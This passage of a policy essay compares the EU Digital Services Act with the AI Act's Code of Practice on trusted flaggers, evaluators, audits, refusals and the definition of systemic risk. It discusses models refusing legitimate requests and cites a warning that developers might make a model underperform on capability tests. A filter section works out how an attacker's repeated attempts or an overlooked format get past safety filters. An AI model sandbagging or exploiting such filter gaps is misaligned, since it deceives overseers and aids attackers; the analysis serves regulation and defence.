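| Recommender systems | DSA Articles 27 and 38: explain the main ranking criteria and, on very large platforms, offer a version without profiling | No specific rule, though the GDPR restricts profiling |
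| Advertising | DSA Article 26: label each advertisement and identify the advertiser | No specific rule, though consumer and data protection law apply |
| User information | DSA Article 35(1)(i) | AI Act Article 50: tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Children | DSA Article 28: ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security | AI Act bans on harmfully exploiting a person's age and on generating child sexual abuse material |
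| Deepfakes | DSA Article 35(1)(k) | AI Act Article 50, and the ban on "nudification" apps |

The Code's scope almost completely explains why it leaves out measures for recommender systems and advertising. If a social network uses a language model to rank posts, the network sets the ranking criteria, and the DSA applies to the network regardless of which model it uses.

The rules on advertising bind only online platforms, so a chatbot that does not count as one has more freedom over advertising. Article 26 forbids platforms to target advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions. The EDPB points out that this ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis for using the data under the GDPR. The Code addresses a related danger, harmful manipulation, which includes personalised targeting. A signatory must therefore assess whether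 its model could tailor persuasion to individuals, even if no one sells advertisements with it.

The Code's scope is a weaker justification for leaving out measures to protect children. Age checks and parental controls belong to the product, because a provider that sells access to businesses never deals with the child. But a provider could filter child sexual abuse images from the training data, or train the model to refuse sexual role play with anyone who appears to be a child, and the Code mentions neither measure. It lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images only as possible systemic risks, and a signatory may conclude that they are not systemic.

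EU law divides the work of identifying deepfakes among AI providers, the organisations that use their systems, and platforms. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. A business or public body that uses such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. A separate voluntary code on marking and labelling is meant to help companies meet both duties. Article 50 does not require private individuals to disclose deepfakes they make for personal purposes, so the platform's own marking under Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act still matters.

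A label does little to help someone whose face appears in a fake nude image, because the image harms them even if viewers know it is fake. The EU's legislators therefore used the Digital Omnibus on AI to ban "nudification" apps, which produce such images from ordinary photographs. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

### How trusted flaggers work

Anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal, but the platform must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers. To get this status, an organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator of the member state where it is established. It must show that it has expertise in detecting illegal content, is independent of online platforms, and works diligently, accurately and objectively. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the status is valid across the EU, wherever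 the platform is based.

Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* that national coordinators had appointed 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026. They include child protection hotlines, consumer organisations, fact-checkers and private anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, such as the Central Bank of Ireland, which flags scams. Their notices get priority only within their own field, so an animal welfare group's complaint about a pirated film would not.

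A notice must explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, such as a web address. The sender also gives a name and email address, except in cases of child sexual abuse, and states that the notice is in good faith. The platform then decides for itself whether to act, and tells the sender its decision and how to contest it.

If a notice would let a diligent provider recognise that content is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the law treats the platform as knowing about the content. The platform can then lose its protection from liability if it leaves the content online.

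Each flagger must also publish a report at least once a year on how many notices it sent, to which companies, about what, and with what result. If a flagger sends many inaccurate or poorly supported notices, the platform must report this to the coordinator that appointed the flagger. The coordinator suspends the flagger's status if it finds legitimate reasons to investigate, and revokes the status if the flagger no longer meets the conditions.

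In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public posts about migrant smuggling and related subjects, and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to issue binding removal orders. A coalition of 28 rights organisations wants the Commission to withdraw these powers, arguing that platforms would treat Frontex's notices as orders.

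The critics rely on paragraph 31 of the Commission's draft guidelines on trusted flaggers, published in May 2026, which recommends that authorities with the power to order removals should not be trusted flaggers. Frontex could only request such orders, so the paragraph does not quite apply to it. The concern behind it is still relevant, because a platform may be reluctant to refuse a notice if the sender can ask a national authority to follow it with an order.

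### Why flagging needs a published item

This system works because an illegal post stays in one place where other people can see it. The flagger sends the post's address, and the platform's reviewer looks at the same post. If the platform removes it, nobody else sees it there.

A chatbot's answer usually has none of these properties. One person sees it, in a private conversation that no hotline can search, and it often has no public address. By the time anyone complains, the person who asked has already read the answer, and deleting it would not stop the chatbot from answering the same question for another user, perhaps differently.

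An expert organisation could still report a pattern, for example that wording requests a certain way makes a model explain how to build a weapon. Such a report resembles a software bug report more than a DSA notice. The provider has to reproduce the problem, find out how far it extends, and then retrain the model or adjust a filter, rather than take down one item. Either change may cause harmless requests to fail.

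There is also a legal obstacle. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) argued in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* that a standalone generative AI service fits none of the DSA's three categories of intermediary, which transmit, temporarily store or host other people's information. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT has since weakened that view as a general rule. The system can work normally when a user posts a model's output on a social network, because the output is then published content like any other.

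The Code gives experts no priority channel, though the drafters could still have included one without adopting the rest of Article 22. With such a channel, a biosecurity laboratory that finds a serious jailbreak could have a right to a quick review and a reasoned reply, much as a child protection hotline does.

### What does the Code offer outsiders instead?

In the European Commission's text, Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, lists several ways for outsiders to report problems, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws). Signatories must take these methods into account but need not adopt each one. People who report problems have no right to have their reports prioritised or to receive a decision on them.

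Two other provisions are firmer. Under Measure 9.1, signatories must tell users, other companies and third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the signatory or the authorities. Appendix 4.5 calls for secure channels through which outsiders can report security issues, or an alternative that achieves the same objective.

The most substantial substitute is the external evaluator, a person or body independent of the provider that tests a model for systemic risk. Evaluators take part at two stages. Before a model's release, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified external evaluators test it in addition to their own staff. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill and proper information security. They should also get adequate computing power and enough time, which means at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

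The appendix lets a signatory skip external testing in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the Code's conditions. Among other things, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The second is when the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the lack of an external evaluator to the AI Office.

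After release, Measure 3.5 requires providers to give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access, again with an exception for similarly safe or safer models. They get the most capable version on the market for the risk in question, its chains of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. If the public version refuses to help design a pathogen, evaluators cannot tell whether it could have helped. A version without trained refusals shows what an attacker could obtain by defeating the safeguards.

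The signatory may use these evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train its models on the test questions or answers without permission. Otherwise a later model could pass the same test because it had been trained on it.

Evaluators also get protection from retaliation. The signatory may not sue them or take technical measures such as closing their accounts because they tested the model or published what they found. In return, they must not:

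- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- use their findings to threaten anyone;
- ignore the signatory's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

Under that procedure, the signatory cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Without this limit, a company could suppress an embarrassing result indefinitely by calling it a security risk.

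Each signatory to the Code selects its own evaluators, whereas a national authority appoints trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act. The signatory must publish its selection criteria for post-release evaluators, but rejected applicants cannot appeal to an outside body. The Code's protection from retaliation covers only independent external evaluators, so a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak without being admitted as one probably cannot rely on it. However, evaluators learn much more than flaggers, who mostly see what the public can see.

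### Audits and access to data

Unlike external evaluators, who test a model, a DSA auditor checks a company's compliance. The yearly audit covers all the platform's duties under Chapter III of the DSA, from handling notices to mitigating systemic risk, along with its commitments under DSA codes of conduct and crisis protocols. The platform must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions and refrain from influencing the result. It cannot use the same auditor for more than ten consecutive years.

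The Code has no equivalent of the DSA's mandatory independent audit. Signatories review their own frameworks each year, including whether they followed them. They obtain external assurance only "as appropriate", and need regular external security reviews only where their internal expertise is inadequate. Model testing cannot fill this gap. An evaluator may discover that a filter is weak, but will not normally learn that managers ignored a warning about it or released the model before completing a promised test. The AI Office can request documents that would reveal this, but it has to know what to look for.

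Researchers outside the company are also better placed under the DSA. Article 40 lets them obtain internal platform data to study systemic risks in the EU and whether mitigations work. An applicant must:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the work;
- be able to keep the data secure;
- show that the project needs the data;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

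The Digital Services Coordinator in the platform's country of establishment approves the researcher and sends the platform a request for data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days. Under a separate rule, researchers from non-profit bodies outside universities can also study publicly accessible data on the platform.

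The Code says signatories should consider supporting scientific study of their models, but it gives researchers no right to demand anything. External evaluators have access to the model but not to records of how people use it. A researcher with access to a model can ask it 10,000 questions about voting and count the false answers, but would need the company's logs to learn how many people asked such questions before an election and what they were told.

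Privacy partly justifies the difference, since people tell chatbots things they would not post publicly. But Article 40 of the DSA already protects sensitive data by requiring researchers to be vetted and to meet security conditions, and a similar procedure for aggregated or anonymised chatbot logs seems feasible. Without one, outsiders will know much less about how models behave in ordinary use than about their capabilities.

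### What users lose when a model refuses

When a platform removes a user's post, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect, if it has the user's contact details. The statement must give the facts and the law or rule the platform relied on, disclose any use of automated tools, and explain how to challenge the decision. The same duty applies if the platform demotes the post, cuts off payments for it or suspends the account.

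The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform cannot use software alone to decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the user can go to a certified dispute settlement body, which should normally decide within 90 days. The platform pays that body's fees if the user wins. A user who loses does not have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The user can also go to court at any stage.

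The Commission enforces these rights. It has accepted commitments from Meta to make reporting and complaint systems easily accessible on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

The Code gives no such rights to a user whose prompt a model refuses. A virologist, for example, may be unable to tell from a refusal whether the model declined or a separate classifier blocked the answer, or which rule applied. The signatory must give the AI Office a list of topics on which its model should refuse requests, but it need not show users that list, explain individual refusals or let anyone appeal.

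There are good reasons to treat a model's refusal differently from a platform's removal of content. A full appeal for every refused prompt would be excessive, because a refusal does not erase anything the user has published, and the user can reword the question or try another model. A precise explanation of the refusal could also show an attacker how to get past the filter.

These reasons are weaker when a company restricts a user rather than refusing a single prompt. It may close an account, reject a scientist's application for vetted access or, as OpenAI does with Astra, have the model refuse more broadly for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A flagged user may not know about the flag and cannot escape it by rewording a question. In these cases, a short statement of reasons and human review would be a small burden compared with the harm of a mistake.

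The GDPR may sometimes help, because it restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EDPB does not rule out that even a recommender system's choice of content could be such a decision, particularly if the consequences are serious. A flag that shuts a researcher out of a tool they need for work seems at least as strong a case, but ordinary refusals would rarely qualify.

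### Must a signatory weigh a safeguard's effect on rights?

Unlike Article 35, the Code has no express duty to consider how mitigation measures affect fundamental rights. Its recital on targeted methods comes closest, but concerns beneficial capabilities rather than rights.

The glossary could provide some basis for such a duty, since it defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A filter that blocks every question about viruses is arguably not necessary if a narrower one would work as well. But this test only applies to choices between equally effective safeguards. It does not require a signatory to accept slightly more risk to avoid blocking legitimate medical or political questions.

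The list of risks does not solve the problem either. It includes risks to freedom of expression, but excessive refusals would hardly count as systemic because they come from the safeguards rather than from a model's high-impact capabilities.

The omission matters most for harmful manipulation, where a cautious provider might restrict political persuasion in general. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata warn that vague duties on systemic risk could lead to restrictions on speech, especially since the Commission, a political body, enforces them. They single out the AI Act's phrase "society as a whole" as particularly open to abuse. The Commission must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it supervises providers, which limits what it can demand but doesn't address companies that block too much on their own initiative.

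### Are fundamental rights missing from the Code's main risks?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the four specified systemic risks the Code makes signatories address leave out fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation. They see the list as a compromise after a dispute over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms that may already affect many vulnerable people. In their view, large-scale discrimination and false information could threaten society as seriously as some of the listed risks.

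The main reply is that the Code can still cover these risks through Measure 2.1, which requires signatories to search for risks to fundamental rights as well and to treat any they find systemic like the four specified risks. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that providers and the AI Office will use the measure much.

Much depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. They distinguish three readings:

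- **The type of risk** must be new with the most advanced models. Discrimination would then fail, because older models discriminate too.
- **The level of risk** must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
- **The capability** behind the risk must be present in the most advanced models, though simpler models may have it as well. Most harms from generated text would then qualify.

They would prefer something like the third reading but conclude that the second fits the law best. Under the second reading, they think large-scale discrimination qualifies, though they admit the evidence is mixed. Some research finds that larger models show less explicit bias, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in some model families. Advanced models also tend to have more uses, so the same bias can reach more people.

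False statements that a model presents as fact, known as hallucinations, are a harder case. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but if better models make fewer errors, the risk is hardly specific to them, which is a problem for the legal argument. The overall risk could still be greater if people are more likely to trust and act on fluent, well-presented answers. Hacker and colleagues think this gives the legal argument narrow support at best.

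The drafters responded, in the note to the third draft, that other laws address some serious risks better. Those laws cover these risks only in part. The DSA covers discrimination and false information about elections if a very large platform builds the model into its service, but many AI products run elsewhere. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not most ordinary chatbots.

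The reply based on Measure 2.1 is somewhat stronger than its critics acknowledge, because the signatory must describe in its Model Report how it searched for risks of all five types. If a company dismissed discrimination without analysis, the AI Office could see that and object, but the public usually could not see it because the published summary need not include the search. Adding discrimination to the specified risks would guarantee an assessment, but a provider could object that the Code was going beyond the AI Act's definition. Hacker and colleagues therefore mainly propose changing the Act itself, by dropping the link between systemic risk and the most advanced models and using separate thresholds to decide which providers have the heavier duties.

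## Where does wording made for platforms fit model risk poorly?

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the systemic risks of AI models. The phrase would fit well in the DSA. Several other terms in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and in Appendix 1 of the Code, also suit an online platform better than a model, or mean different things in the two laws. These terms influence which dangers a provider looks for and which measures it considers, whether or not the legislators took them from the DSA.

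### Reach

The DSA starts from a platform's number of users. This is a reasonable first measure of the platform's danger, because a false post about polling day, for example, harms an election only if many voters see it.

The AI Act also refers to reach, but not very consistently. Under Article 3(65), a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' "reach", and according to recital 110, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Recital 111 attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", but under the same sentence a model can also qualify as presenting systemic risks because of the impact of its reach. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models, includes a presumption of high impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

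In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define a model's reach as the number of people who interact directly with it. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question has little effect on each user, but the effects add up across millions of people, even if the model isn't advanced. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but expect them to be less severe than the harms from dangerous capabilities, because reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes".

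The count leaves out people who only see a model's output, since it would otherwise include nearly every internet user. It also leaves out people who run a downloaded model privately, because they are too few to affect the total. Both choices are sensible for measuring bias, but someone planning a biological attack might well run the model privately, and the victims may never have used the model.

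Reducing a model's number of users therefore reduces some risks much more than others. If a provider cuts the number from ten million to ten thousand, the total harm from bias should fall about a thousandfold. But the risk of an attack barely changes if the attacker is among the remaining ten thousand, so for that risk, who has access matters much more than how many people do.

The Code partly allows for this. Appendix 1 lists characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, including "reach-dependent" and "asymmetric impact". "Asymmetric impact" means that a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

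### Propagation at scale

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The DSA also addresses the spread of harm, but Hacker and colleagues point out that harm on a platform spreads horizontally, from user to user, while a model's faults spread vertically, into the products that other companies build on it. If a widely used model is biased, the recruitment, lending and content moderation tools that rely on it may all make the same mistake at the same time.

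The direction of spread affects who can stop it. When spread is horizontal, a platform can slow a post down while people are sharing it. A model provider is at the start of the chain and often cannot see what happens at the end. If other companies use the model through the provider's servers, one correction can reach all their products at once. If they have downloaded the weights, each company has to install the corrected version, and some will not.

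Appendix 1 treats propagation across the value chain as an essential characteristic of systemic risk, but the phrase fits biological attacks awkwardly. One person can get dangerous help directly from the model, with no other company involved, and the attack does not pass from product to product. The best defence of the wording is that the dangerous capability spreads, since each product built on the model may give access to it, perhaps with a weaker filter than the provider's own. That reading is fair, but the phrase fits bias without that interpretation, and bias is not one of the Code's four specified risks.

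### Content, dissemination and recall

"Content" suggests separate items, such as posts or videos, that a moderator can find, judge and remove, and "dissemination" suggests that someone spreads them to an audience. A model usually produces an answer for one person, and any dissemination happens later, often on a platform. Appendix 1 of the Code refers to risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content" but leaves out the recital's word "dissemination", possibly for this reason. The CMPF likewise observes that the AI Act's duties apply to developers and are largely detached from the later effects of spreading content.

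The word "content" also describes the most serious risks poorly, because deleting one answer doesn't remove the model's dangerous capability. The provider has to remove that capability or control access to it.

Moderators can often judge a post by looking at it, whereas the same model output may be harmless or dangerous depending on who asked for it. For example, a program that finds a security flaw is useful to the company that owns the software but dangerous if a criminal uses it.

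Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory whose model poses unacceptable risks must "withdraw, or recall" it where necessary. "Recall" comes from product safety law, but it also assumes that somebody still controls the dangerous object. Recalls work for cars because manufacturers can trace many of the owners, who have good reason to bring a dangerous car in. A provider can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't switch off copies that others have downloaded, and anyone planning to misuse a copy has good reason to keep it.

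### A filter that misses one attempt in a hundred

The difference between items and capabilities also changes what counts as a good filter. Suppose a platform's harmful posts would get a million views without a filter, and the filter misses 1 in 100 of them. If the missed posts are no more popular than the others, about 10,000 views remain, so the filter removes 99% of the exposure. For most hate speech or false voting instructions, that would be an excellent result.

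Suppose a model provider has an equally accurate filter, which misses 1 dangerous request in 100. An attacker who needs only one answer can keep trying. Over 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

A filter that is ten times better reduces the platform's remaining views to 1,000. It also reduces the attacker's chance of success over 300 attempts to about 26%, but the attacker can raise it back to 95% by using software to make 3,000 attempts. To keep the chance over 300 attempts down to 1%, the provider would need a filter that misses only about 1 request in 30,000.

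These figures assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of success in the next. Real attempts rarely are. For example, a filter might miss every request in one obscure format and block all the others. An attacker who repeated a blocked request 300 times would never succeed, while one who discovered the format would succeed every time and could tell others. Attackers also learn from refusals. The true chance could therefore be much lower or much higher than 95%.

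The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. If the provider closes an account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker's chance falls to about 18% per account. But the attacker may open more accounts, and nobody counts attempts on a downloaded model.

A single answer is also not enough to carry out most attacks. Someone building a weapon needs materials, practical skill and probably many correct answers. If the plan required ten answers and the attacker made 300 independent attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten would be about 60%.

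The main distinction is between harms that a single failure can cause and harms that build up over many failures, and both kinds occur on platforms and in models. One post of someone's home address on a platform can do damage however well the filter performs on average. Bias in a model is more like exposure to harmful posts, because a provider that prevents 99% of biased answers probably prevents most of the harm. The Code's standard for safety mitigations, "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", suits risks from determined attackers. It is less helpful for bias, which appears when people ask ordinary questions.

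### What does "specific to high-impact capabilities" mean?

The phrase that most clearly separates the AI Act's systemic risk from the DSA's is also the hardest to interpret. Hacker and colleagues' three readings, discussed above for discrimination, give different results for other harms. The table applies them to only this part of the definition, and the column on fake nude images is an inference from their argument.

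| What must be specific to the most advanced models? | Help with biological weapons | Discrimination | Fake nude images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of risk | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A significantly higher level of risk | Passes | Disputed | Probably fails |
| A capability they have, even if simpler models share it | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The reading based on the type of risk is too strict to be plausible. Older models already posed some risk of helping with cyber-attacks or biological terrorism, so this reading would exclude even risks that the Code always requires signatories to assess.

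The reading based on the level of risk has better support. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which are both matters of degree, and recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capability. On this reading, a biological risk can qualify if the most advanced models give attackers significantly more help than earlier ones.

The Commission's interpretation also counts against the broadest reading. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk because its capabilities fall short of the most advanced, but the provider must prove this. If capabilities that ordinary models share were enough to create systemic risk, falling short of the most advanced models would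 not show that a model poses none.

The Code's wording is less clear. In Appendix 1, being "specific to high-impact capabilities" is an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, while increasing with capability is only a contributing one. If "specific" meant only that the risk is higher in better models, the contributing characteristic would add very little. This slightly favours a broader reading, but probably not enough to outweigh the Commission's guidelines, so the reading based on the level of risk probably still holds.

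Under this reading, which Hacker and colleagues reluctantly accept, a risk that is roughly equal in advanced and less advanced models does not count as systemic, however high it is. If cheap models caught up with the best ones at helping with some form of attack, the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models and so would not count as systemic, even though more people would have access to that help.

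A related difficulty is the "moving target problem". A model can lose its systemic-risk status because competitors release better models, even if its own risks and uses stay the same, whereas a very large platform keeps its status as long as it has enough users.

Two rules limit the problems this wording causes. The computing threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, and signatories must assess the four specified risks however "specific" is interpreted. The Code has no equivalent safeguard for other risks.

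### Harms that capability tiers miss

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images generated and spread on the platform at no fewer than 23,000. The wording of platform regulation describes much of this well, because the images were separate items that people could count and remove, and their spread made the harm worse.

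Capability tiers are a poor way to describe the risk of people using image models to undress others in photographs. It is hard to think of a useful tier, because models far from the frontier can already do this. The harm depends more on how many people have access, whether the product blocks such requests, and how easily users can publish the result. A tier based on realism would rank the better image model as more dangerous, although a cruder fake can also humiliate the person it depicts.

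The Code also lets signatories set criteria for acceptable risk that don't use tiers, and these would work better here. A signatory could set a maximum success rate for prohibited requests, with a much stricter limit for images of children. But signatories set these criteria only for risks they have identified as systemic. A signatory could argue that abuse is not specific to high-impact capabilities if weaker models enable it just as well, and so never set a criterion for it.

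A tier based on ability in mathematics and programming would also be a poor measure of discrimination risk, because a model may improve at both without becoming any more or less fair. Röttger and colleagues argue that harms from widespread use require different methods of detection and mitigation from those used for dangerous capabilities. For example, protecting the weights from theft does not stop a model from repeating gender stereotypes in the stories it writes.

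They nevertheless found the Code's third draft compatible with addressing these harms, because providers could include tests for bias in their Model Reports. The Code does seem to allow this, but it is much less certain that a company would choose to do it for a harm it can argue is not systemic.

### Do the two laws share one idea of systemic risk?

*Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) argues that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act form a single regulatory model. Under both, a company must identify and reduce threats to society under the Commission's supervision, and to do this it must interpret contested values such as public security. Palumbo suggests that the laws cover platforms and models for a similar reason, because both are infrastructure that other parts of society depend on.

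Palumbo doubts that the differences in wording matter much. The DSA's list of risks is open-ended, while the AI Act's appears closed, but the AI Act's list includes "society as a whole", which is broad enough to cover almost anything. The AI Act refers to effects on the "Union market" and the DSA to risks "in the Union", yet both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Palumbo accepts that harm spreads differently through platforms and models, and that a model with few customers can still pose a systemic risk, but he does not think these differences make the effects on society different in kind.

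Hacker and colleagues give the wording more weight and conclude that the DSA "actually does a better job" of identifying systemic risk. The DSA doesn't limit the concept to the most advanced services or require an effect on the market. They draw on financial regulation, where systemic risk is the risk that failures spread between institutions and threaten the whole system. A definition tied to the capabilities of individual models can miss that risk, for example if several moderately capable models fail together.

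Hacker and colleagues also object that the reference to the market fits some harms badly, because discrimination violates human dignity whether or not it has a measurable economic effect. They would prefer to read "Union market" as including the rights that EU law protects within it, which would bring their position closer to Palumbo's. They still disagree with Palumbo about the phrase "specific to high-impact capabilities". Palumbo treats capabilities mainly as a way to decide which models the rules cover, whereas Hacker and colleagues show that the phrase also restricts which risks count.

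Palumbo's account of how the laws distribute responsibility is convincing, but it is much less useful for choosing a measure, because a company deciding between slowing the spread of a post and restricting access to a capability needs to know how the harm arises. Hacker and colleagues are right that the DSA's list of risks covers discrimination and intimate-image abuse more naturally. But the DSA's audience threshold would be a poor way to find a dangerous model before many people use it, and the list provides no test for when an effect becomes systemic.

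### The case for a definition based on capability

Capability has a major practical advantage over reach because a provider can test it before release. By the time a model has millions of users, it may be too late to withhold it. This matters most for harms that are severe and irreversible. Röttger and colleagues also say that a criterion based on reach alone would burden more providers, could draw attention away from what some people consider the most serious risks, and would require the regulator to have expertise in both kinds of harm.

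*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Commission's research service, shows how a regulator could measure capability. The regulator would run models on a varied set of standard tests, including science questions, mathematics and programming, and combine the scores into one number. It would weight the scores using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the patterns explaining most of the variation between models. A model that scored at least as high as a reference model would count as having high-impact capabilities. Developers usually run such tests anyway, so the extra cost would be low.

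The reference model in their example is GPT-4o, from 2024, which today's leading models far exceed. They recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months. They also warn that companies might deliberately make a model underperform, and that the tests must match the capabilities of interest. Programming tests, for example, would not effectively assess biological capabilities.

ESM3, a specialised biology model that designs proteins and predicts their structure and function, illustrates that last problem. Anyone can download its smallest version. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and other researchers think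 current biological models are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

ESM3 would still be hard to bring under the AI Act's rules. Training even the largest version took about a tenth of the computation above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate models below that threshold, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But a model must first be general-purpose, and the Commission's main indicator of that is the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 does none of these. The Commission allows exceptions for other models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

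A capability-based definition therefore works best if it specifies what a model can do in each dangerous field. The Code's tiers come closer to this than a general score does, but they apply only to models that the AI Act already covers.

Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the thresholds for regulation, which would solve part of the problem. The provider of an advanced model could no longer dismiss discrimination by arguing that older models discriminate too. But Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may keep thresholds for computing power or capability, to spare small companies and concentrate enforcement. A simple image model that undresses people, or a small protein model, could then meet the definition of systemic risk and still fall outside Article 55.

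## What happens when both sets of rules apply to one product?

ChatGPT is subject to the heaviest duties under both the DSA and the AI Act, because it has so many users and OpenAI builds it on such capable models. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service in that tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

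Until then only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had that status. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google. The companies count their own users. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives 185.6 million for ChatGPT search in the six months to 30 September 2026, about 17% more than the earlier figure.

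The extra duties do not bind OpenAI yet. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the company four months from notification, until January 2027, to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks under Article 34 and take measures against them under Article 35. It must also set up an independent compliance function, prepare for yearly audits, and open a public archive of the advertisements it shows.

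Some lighter DSA duties already apply. For example, OpenAI has a form for reporting illegal content and publishes its user numbers. Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA in its transparency reports since 2024.

### How much of ChatGPT does the designation cover?

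Under the DSA, a search engine lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits that definition when it searches the web and answers with links. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can also answer without searching. OpenAI did not contest the label, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

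People also use ChatGPT to draft letters, fix code or talk through a personal problem, none of which needs a search. Before the designation, Barata argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense. He wanted the law to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers, even when those answers draw on a search. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has since asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps.

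Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. On that comparison, ordinary chat could stay outside the designation. But Article 34 also requires providers to assess risks from "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as one. The Commission, in cooperation with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can also investigate the functions behind a designated service and any related system.

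The broader reading seems more workable. Users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when a question needs the web. Answers with and without web search appear in the same window, often in the same conversation, so a risk assessment limited to answers that used search would be hard to carry out. It would also omit the effects of the automatic decision whether to search, which is surely part of the search function.

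Designating ChatGPT as a search engine also matters because several DSA rules bind only online platforms, including those on trusted flaggers, out-of-court dispute settlement and advertising to children. PPC Land counts Articles 26 and 28 among the advertising rules that matter for all three services designated that day, but the wording of both articles covers online platforms, so they fit Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated as platforms, better than ChatGPT. Because the trusted flagger rules bind only platforms, the designation does not give a biosecurity laboratory or a child protection hotline a priority reporting channel, and the Code does not provide one either.

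### Recommendations, advertisements and research data

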